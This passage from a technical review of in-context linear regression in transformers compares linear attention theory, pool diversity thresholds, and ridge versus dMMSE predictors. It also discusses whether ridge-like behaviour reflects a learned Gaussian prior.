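This seems to contradict Raventós and colleagues, whose transformers still matched dMMSE at 64 vectors in eight dimensions. Model size and training probably explain much of the difference. At D = 20, the two-block network has roughly 4,400 weights and sees 4,000 distinct sequences, while the transformers of Raventós and colleagues have 1.6 million weights and see 128 million sequences. A small gap is also weak evidence of good in-context learning, because a model that always predicted zero would have almost no gap.

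### A bound on the number of tasks

*How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2023) proves a bound for nearly the same model, without the vector b. It assumes Gaussian weight vectors, inputs and noise, and a fixed context length K. Training is a single pass of stochastic gradient descent over T tasks, with one sequence per task and a learning rate that starts small enough and halves in stages.

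Starting from A = 0, the expected error above that of the best possible A is, up to a constant factor, at most

$$\text{(a term for the remaining distance from the start)}+\bigl(\text{signal variance}+\sigma^2\bigr)\frac{D_{\text{eff}}\log T}{T}.$$

The effective dimension D_eff counts roughly how many of the D² entries of A the training data can determine. It is

$$D_{\text{eff}}=\sum_{i,j}\min\Bigl\{1,\Bigl(\frac{\gamma_0 T}{\log T}\,\lambda_i\tilde\lambda_j\Bigr)^2\Bigr\},$$

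where γ₀ is the initial learning rate, and λ_i and λ̃_j are the eigenvalues of the covariances of x and Xᵀy/K. When the inputs spread evenly over all directions and T is large, D_eff is D², so the error falls as D²/T apart from logarithms. When a few directions carry most of the input variance, D_eff can be far smaller. If the variance halves from each direction to the next, the bound is of order (K² + log² T)·(log T)/T for large T, with no dependence on D.

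Wu and colleagues also compare the best A with the optimally tuned ridge predictor. The two errors are of the same order if the test contexts are about as long as the training contexts and the signal variance is at most a constant multiple of the noise variance. Linear attention can do much worse than ridge when the signal variance is larger. With K = 2D, the asymptotic formulas give errors of 0.50 for linear attention and 0.41 for ridge when the signal and noise variances are equal, and 0.34 and 0.03 when the signal variance is 32 times the noise variance.

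The bound only loosely supports what Raventós and colleagues observed, though the paper presents it as a theoretical justification. Each task in the theorem supplies one sequence, so T corresponds to the number of sequences N, not to the pool size M. This is also why the theorem needs about D² tasks, while a pool of a few times D vectors is enough in the theory of Lu and colleagues, which reuses each vector with fresh inputs. The bound explains why a model this simple learns from few tasks. It doesn't explain why a larger model wouldn't store them, because without repeated tasks there is no pool to memorize.

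Wu and colleagues reuse tasks when they train a three-layer transformer on 64 sequences per task with D = 20. Its error approaches that of ridge regression as the number of tasks grows. But 64 sequences per task is far fewer than the 3,900 that Raventós and colleagues used with a pool of 32,768 tasks.

### Pools that spread unevenly

Linear attention uses almost nothing besides R, so its error on new tasks should depend on how the pool vectors spread as well as how many there are. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to pools drawn from a Gaussian with any covariance and test tasks drawn from another. The new-task error has two parts, the first of which depends on the test tasks only through their total variance. The second is an inner product between the test covariance and a matrix that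 depends on the training covariance, so it measures how well the two covariances match.

In the main example, D = 120, K = 2D and N = 4D², and the variance of the training tasks declines evenly from the strongest direction to the weakest. A larger pool always lowers the error if the new tasks have the same covariance as the training tasks, but it can raise the error if every new task lies along a single weak direction.

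This follows from the expression for A. With a large pool, the weak direction hardly matters in training, so the model learns to shrink z almost to zero there, but it still passes on noise from the strong directions. For tasks along the weakest direction, a rough calculation with unlimited tasks and sequences gives an error above the noise of about 1.14 times the signal variance, compared with 1 times for always predicting zero. Letey and colleagues report that their alignment measure also predicts the performance of nonlinear transformers trained on regression.

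By the same reasoning, a well-chosen pool could be very small. In the large-D limit, linear attention trained on D + 1 vectors with mean zero and identity covariance would have the same error on new tasks as if it were trained on an unlimited pool. The random-feature network that Turnbull and Simon trained on the corners of a tetrahedron behaved similarly.

### Is attention what makes the difference?

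Tong and Pehlevan's *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks* (2024) shows that in-context regression does not require attention. An attention layer has the multiplication of each y_i with its x_i built in, but an MLP has no mechanism for comparing positions, so it has to learn from data how to combine them. Lu and colleagues leave open whether networks without this built-in multiplication need more training sequences.

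Linear attention cannot memorize the pool because it can only apply one fixed linear map to Xᵀy. An MLP with enough hidden neurons is not limited this way and could in principle approximate dMMSE, as Turnbull and Simon's kernels do with enough samples.

### Two kinds of threshold

Linear attention's transition occurs at M = D, where the pool vectors first cover every direction, and a few multiples of D are enough to estimate their covariance fairly well. Given enough sequences, linear attention reaches the lowest training loss available to it at every pool size, and for large pools the parameter setting that achieves this also works on new tasks. The transformer's diversity threshold is the pool size beyond which more training no longer moves the model towards a predictor with a much lower loss. Linear attention's transition follows from what the model can represent, but explaining the transformer's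 threshold requires explaining how it trains.

Linear attention has no diversity threshold by the definition Raventós and colleagues use, and it cannot show transience. A model's excess error on each test is its distance to the predictor that is optimal for that test. According to the formulas, both errors fall steadily as N grows beyond D² for any pool size, even a pool of D/2 vectors. More sequences therefore bring linear attention closer to both predictors at once, so curves for different amounts of data never cross.

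The theory still shows that adapting to the pool's covariance can't explain what changes in a transformer at a pool size of 16,384. With that many vectors in eight dimensions, the eigenvalues of R are all within about 5 percent of 1, so the pool's covariance is nearly the same as the Gaussian's. By a rough calculation, adapting to it would lower linear attention's squared error by about 0.0003. At the last position, dMMSE could lower the error by about 0.3, a thousand times as much.

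The covariance may matter for transformers at much smaller pools. In the runs of Carroll and colleagues, transformers only partly approached ridge with pools of 6 or 8 vectors and came closer with 16 or more, so the change falls about where M passes D. A transformer's early, ridge-like stage could therefore also depend on the pool covering every direction, but transformers also memorize very small pools fastest, which would cut the stage short too. Training transformers on nine vectors with exactly identity covariance, and on nine random ones, would help separate these explanations. If coverage explains the change, the identity-covariance pool should bring the model closer to ridge before it memorizes.

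## Does matching ridge show that the model holds a Gaussian prior?

Above the diversity threshold, a transformer predicts almost like an ideal observer with a Gaussian prior over weight vectors. But it may not have learned that prior. Ridge regression can make the same predictions by fitting the data with a penalty on large weights, and a program can do that without representing a probability distribution.

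### What a matching prediction proves

*What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) illustrates the problem in two dimensions by comparing a Gaussian prior with a spike-and-slab prior, which gives each coordinate a good chance of being almost exactly zero (the spike) and otherwise spreads it widely (the slab). The only data point is x = (1, 1) with y = 1, so the two coordinates of w add up to about 1. The Gaussian prior gives a posterior with a single hump centred on (0.5, 0.5). The spike-and-slab prior puts much of the posterior near (1, 0) and (0, 1), but its mean is also (0.5, 0.5), so both priors give the same prediction for every new input. For x = (1, −1) that prediction is 0, but an observer with the Gaussian prior expects a target near 0, while one with the spike-and-slab prior expects a target near 1 or −1.

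The agreement is specific to this context. A short derivation shows that two priors cannot give the same posterior mean in every context when the noise is Gaussian. Suppose the context has D examples whose inputs are the coordinate axes, so the targets are y = w + noise. If p(y) is the density of the targets under some prior, a standard result called Tweedie's formula gives the posterior mean as

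$$\hat w(y)=y+\sigma^2\,\nabla\log p(y).$$

Ridge regression estimates y/(1 + σ²) here. If the posterior mean equals this estimate for every y, then the density p of y satisfies ∇ log p(y) = −y/(1 + σ²), so p is a Gaussian with variance 1 + σ² in each coordinate. Removing the noise leaves the standard Gaussian as the only possible prior.

A Bayesian predictor that matched ridge exactly in every context would therefore have a Gaussian prior. Trained transformers provide weaker evidence because they match ridge only approximately, on average over typical contexts. By the earlier estimate, a prior over a list of many millions of vectors would also give predictions close to ridge's. A trained network also may not be a Bayesian predictor at all. Squared-error training rewards only the posterior mean, so a network could learn ridge's estimate without representing how uncertain that estimate is.

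### Sampling weight vectors from a trained model

Aswadi and colleagues recover more of the implied distribution by letting the model generate its own data. The models of Raventós and colleagues output a single number, so they provide no distribution to sample from. Aswadi and colleagues instead divide the range from −10 to 10 into 256 bins and train the model to assign each bin a probability, using the log loss common in language modelling. Each bin is about 0.08 wide, much narrower than the noise, which has a standard deviation of 0.5.

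To obtain one weight vector from the model's implied prior, they:

1. draw an input x from the standard Gaussian,
2. sample a target from the model's distribution for that input,
3. add the pair to the sequence and repeat until it has 56 pairs,
4. fit a weight vector to the whole sequence by ordinary least squares.

Repeating this 3,000 times gives a sample of the prior. For a posterior sample, the sequence starts with 8 real examples and the model generates the next 56 targets. This is repeated 100 times for each of 50 prompts.

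If a model has memorized eight weight vectors, its first generated target usually fits several of them. The model conditions on each generated target when it generates the next, so the sequence settles on one vector, and different runs settle on different ones. More generally, by de Finetti's theorem, if the order of the pairs does not affect a sequence's probability, generating the sequence is equivalent to drawing a hidden rule once and then generating every pair independently from it. Least squares on a long sequence recovers that rule. With 56 pairs, the least-squares formula used earlier gives a total squared error of only about 0.04 in the weight vector.

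The theorem applies to an exact Bayesian predictor, but a trained network only approximates one. Aswadi and colleagues say the method needs the network's sequences to become insensitive to order, at least in the long run, but do not verify this for their models. The method also relies entirely on the model's predictions. Its advantage over the usual comparison, which uses one average per position, is that it combines many predictions along a sequence and includes their spread.

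### What the samples show in regression

The regression models have two layers and about 3.5 million parameters. They train on 38 million sequences of 64 pairs, with D = 8, σ² = 0.25, and pools of 1 to 65,536 vectors.

With a pool of 8 vectors, the sampled prior matches the pool. When the prompt comes from a pool vector, the sampled posterior also matches dMMSE's. When the prompt comes from a new vector, the sampled posterior matches neither dMMSE's nor ridge's. Aswadi and colleagues suggest that the model may behave unlike either dMMSE or ridge on such prompts, or that the method may be invalid there because order matters in the generated sequences. They cannot tell which explanation is right.

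As the pool grows, the sampled posteriors move from dMMSE's towards ridge's, both for prompts from the pool and for prompts from new vectors. With 32 vectors, the model's posterior first approaches ridge's during training and later moves to dMMSE's. The distribution over weight vectors therefore shows the same drift towards ridge and the same transience as the predictions. This is better evidence for a Gaussian-like posterior than matching means, but it comes from models trained on the whole distribution of targets and may not hold for models with a single output. The sweep also uses one length of training, so it doesn't show whether more data would reverse the movement at large pools.

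The sampled priors are less informative for large pools, where the pool looks like a Gaussian. Aswadi and colleagues measure the overall difference between two sets of samples, and at high diversity the two distances become hard to tell apart. Measuring how far each sample lies from the nearest pool vector would be a sharper test. With 32,768 vectors, a sample from a memorized pool should have a squared distance of about 0.04 from the nearest pool vector, which is the error of the least-squares fit. For a typical sample from the Gaussian, the earlier estimate gives about 0.9.

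### Pools drawn from a Laplace distribution

If models above the threshold learn the distribution the pool came from, they should stop matching ridge when that distribution isn't Gaussian. Raventós and colleagues found the same threshold with Laplace pools as with Gaussian ones, and above it, more data lowered the error on new Laplace vectors. They conclude that for both Gaussian and Laplace tasks, transformers learn the optimal estimator for the distribution the pool came from.

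The experiment doesn't establish that for the Laplace case. The posterior mean under a Laplace prior has no formula as simple as ridge's, so the baseline is another transformer, trained for 500,000 steps on batches of 512 sequences with a new Laplace vector in each. The plot shows errors on new tasks but has no curve for ridge regression. A model that had learned ridge could also come close to this baseline, especially if the baseline had learned something close to ridge.

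A rough calculation assumes that each Laplace coordinate has variance 1 and treats the dimension as large. Ridge's error above the noise is then about 17 percent higher than the lowest possible after eight examples, and about 4 percent higher after fifteen. This difference would be hard to see in a loss averaged over all positions, especially on a plot designed to show much larger changes.

The baseline could well be near the true optimum, because transformers can learn a non-Gaussian prior when tasks are unlimited. In *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023) trained a 12-layer transformer on ten-dimensional weight vectors whose first coordinate was either 3 or −3, with the other nine drawn from a standard Gaussian. They recovered the model's estimate of the weight vector by keeping the examples fixed, collecting predictions for 20 new inputs and solving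 for the vector that produces them. This vector was almost identical to the posterior mean under the two-part prior, whatever the number of examples.

But every sequence in that experiment had a new weight vector, so it does not show what a model learns from a finite pool. To settle the Laplace case, researchers could compute the optimal predictions by sampling from the posterior, then measure how far a finite-pool model's predictions are from these and from ridge's. Panwar and colleagues already use this kind of sampling for other priors without a convenient formula. The middle of the sequence would be the best place to make the comparison. The optimal predictions would differ more clearly from ridge's if the pool had a more distinctive shape than the Laplace, such as vectors whose coordinates are each 1 or −1.

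### When is a predictor Bayesian?

Raventós and colleagues call the ridge-like behaviour "non-Bayesian" in their paper's title. In the text, they specify that they mean non-Bayesian with respect to the pretraining task distribution, which is the pool. This is correct, since dMMSE is the only Bayes-optimal predictor for the pool. They argue against the idea that Bayesian inference over the training tasks fully explains in-context learning, and their result does count against it.

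Wurgaft and colleagues object to the label. Ridge is Bayes-optimal for the Gaussian prior, so they think the useful question is under which assumptions a model is Bayesian. They cautiously conclude that in-context learning is approximately Bayesian for a learner that prefers simple predictors and learns less and less from each additional training sequence. They acknowledge that the plateaus they see at a constant learning rate don't fit these assumptions.

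Panwar and colleagues take a position between the two. They present evidence that high-capacity transformers often mimic the Bayesian predictor for their training distribution, but they say that generalizing to unseen tasks involves deviating from it. In their conclusion, they call this an "apparent deviation" but do not identify a prior that would remove it. They also define "high-capacity" to mean that some sufficiently large model has the property in question. One transformer that fails to memorize its pool therefore does not refute their claim, because a larger one might succeed.

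Their own data agree with those of the other groups. They repeated the finite-pool regression with pools of 2 to 2²⁰ vectors. After training, the error on new vectors at the full context of 15 examples matched dMMSE's for pools of up to 64 vectors and ridge's for pools of 4,096 or more. For pools of intermediate size, it matched neither. For pools of 128 to 2,048, the error on new vectors fell to ridge's level during training and then rose again, which they call forgetting.

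Panwar and colleagues found a similar trade-off with a pool of task families. Each task was a weighted sum of 10 of the 55 possible products of two input coordinates. The pool fixed which sets of 10 products could occur, and the weights were new in every sequence. As the pool grew from 10 sets to 5,000, the transformer became better on unseen sets and worse on the ones in the pool. Its error on unseen sets approached that of Lasso, a regression method that favours solutions with few nonzero weights. The researchers again used a transformer trained without a limit on the sets in place of the exact Bayesian predictor. But they also plotted Lasso, so this experiment has a reference that doesn't depend on another trained network, which the Laplace experiment lacks.

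Most of this dispute is about which prior to use as the reference. The more important question is whether a learner with reasonable assumptions would behave like ridge after seeing the same training data.

### Would a sensible learner infer a Gaussian?

Acting like ridge regression would make sense if every training sequence had a new weight vector. After seeing 32,768 vectors that looked Gaussian, a learner would then be right to expect the next one to be Gaussian too. But the training sequences reuse the same vectors, and a careful learner would notice the repetition.

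Compare two hypotheses about the training data: every sequence gets a fresh vector from the Gaussian, or every sequence uses one from a fixed list of M vectors, themselves drawn from the Gaussian. For the main model's settings, a sequence of 16 examples provides about 15.6 nats of information about a Gaussian weight vector, by the same estimate as before. Under the fresh-vector hypothesis, a sequence's average log-probability is therefore 15.6 nats lower than if the true vector were known. With a known list, it is lower by at most the logarithm of M, the cost of picking out one entry. For 32,768 vectors that is 10.4 nats. Each sequence then adds an average of at least

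$$15.6-\ln 32{,}768\approx 5.2\ \text{nats}$$

in favour of the fixed list, which multiplies the odds by about 180.

Repeating the vectors therefore improves the learner's estimate of the list and also provides evidence that the vectors come from a list. Under the fresh-vector hypothesis, a new sequence would rarely fit a listed vector closely, because by the earlier estimate, the region that remains plausible after fifteen examples contains about 0.01 listed vectors by chance. In training, every sequence fits one closely. The evidence for the list therefore grows in proportion to the number of sequences for any finite pool, though slowly once the pool exceeds several million vectors and the two hypotheses make similar predictions.

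A learner must also work out which vectors are on the list, but only once. Learning a vector from m sequences adds at most (D/2)·ln(1 + 16m/σ²) nats of loss, or about 23 nats for m = 5. Over five appearances, the fixed list saves about 26 nats per vector, which is enough to offset that loss. With 32,768 vectors, an ideal learner would therefore favour the list after about 164,000 sequences. Raventós and colleagues trained on up to 512 million sequences at this pool size, and their model was still moving towards ridge. These are rough calculations, not published results, but 512 million is more than 3,000 times the estimated 164,000.

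Wurgaft and colleagues must explain that gap through their assumptions about simplicity and slow learning. Their description remains consistent, but it then counts a learner that uses only a tiny fraction of its evidence as "approximately Bayesian".

An ideal learner would infer both that the task pool was drawn from a Gaussian and that the next sequence will use a task from the pool. Only the second inference matters for predicting training sequences. The Gaussian becomes useful when a prompt uses a task from outside the pool.

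### A learner that allows for outside vectors

A learner could leave some probability for vectors outside the pool. Panwar and colleagues give the Bayesian formula for combining families of tasks. It weights each family's prediction in proportion to the family's prior probability times the probability that family gives to the examples, so the weights change as examples arrive. The table applies this formula to the earlier toy pool of slopes +1 and −1 with σ² = 0.25. The mixed prior gives probability one half to the pool and one half to the Gaussian. Every input is again 1, and the targets have no noise.

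| Examples | True slope | dMMSE | Ridge | Mixed prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| 16 | 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 16 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

After four examples, the mixed prior does nearly as well as the better of the two predictors for either slope. A model can therefore memorize the pool without doing badly on new vectors.

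Long training on the pool would lower the probability that a learner gives to vectors outside it, but not to zero. After 128 million sequences without an outside vector, a learner that began with no idea how often they occur would put the chance of one at about 1 in 128 million, a penalty of 19 nats. For a pool of 1,024 vectors, fifteen examples from a new vector favour the Gaussian over the pool by about 35 nats, by a rough calculation, so the learner would still switch to ridge before the end of the sequence.

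Transformers don't seem to switch from dMMSE to ridge when the pool vectors fit the context badly. With pools of about this size, further training makes their predictions on new vectors less like ridge's. The formula of Wurgaft and colleagues doesn't switch either, because it gives dMMSE the same weight in every context. A fully Bayesian version would also update that weight on the examples in the prompt. This might make little difference on pool sequences, where Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the formula, but it would make a large difference on new vectors.

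The samples from the model with 8 pool vectors support the same conclusion. Eight examples from a new vector would be overwhelming evidence against such a small pool, so a learner with the mixed prior would have almost the same posterior as ridge. The samples matched neither reference posterior. If the sampling method is valid on those prompts, the model had no working Gaussian alternative to the pool. Measuring a memorizing model's error on new vectors at each position of a long sequence would test this without sampling. With a mixed prior, the error would fall to ridge's level once the examples had ruled out the pool, whereas with the pool alone it would stay high.
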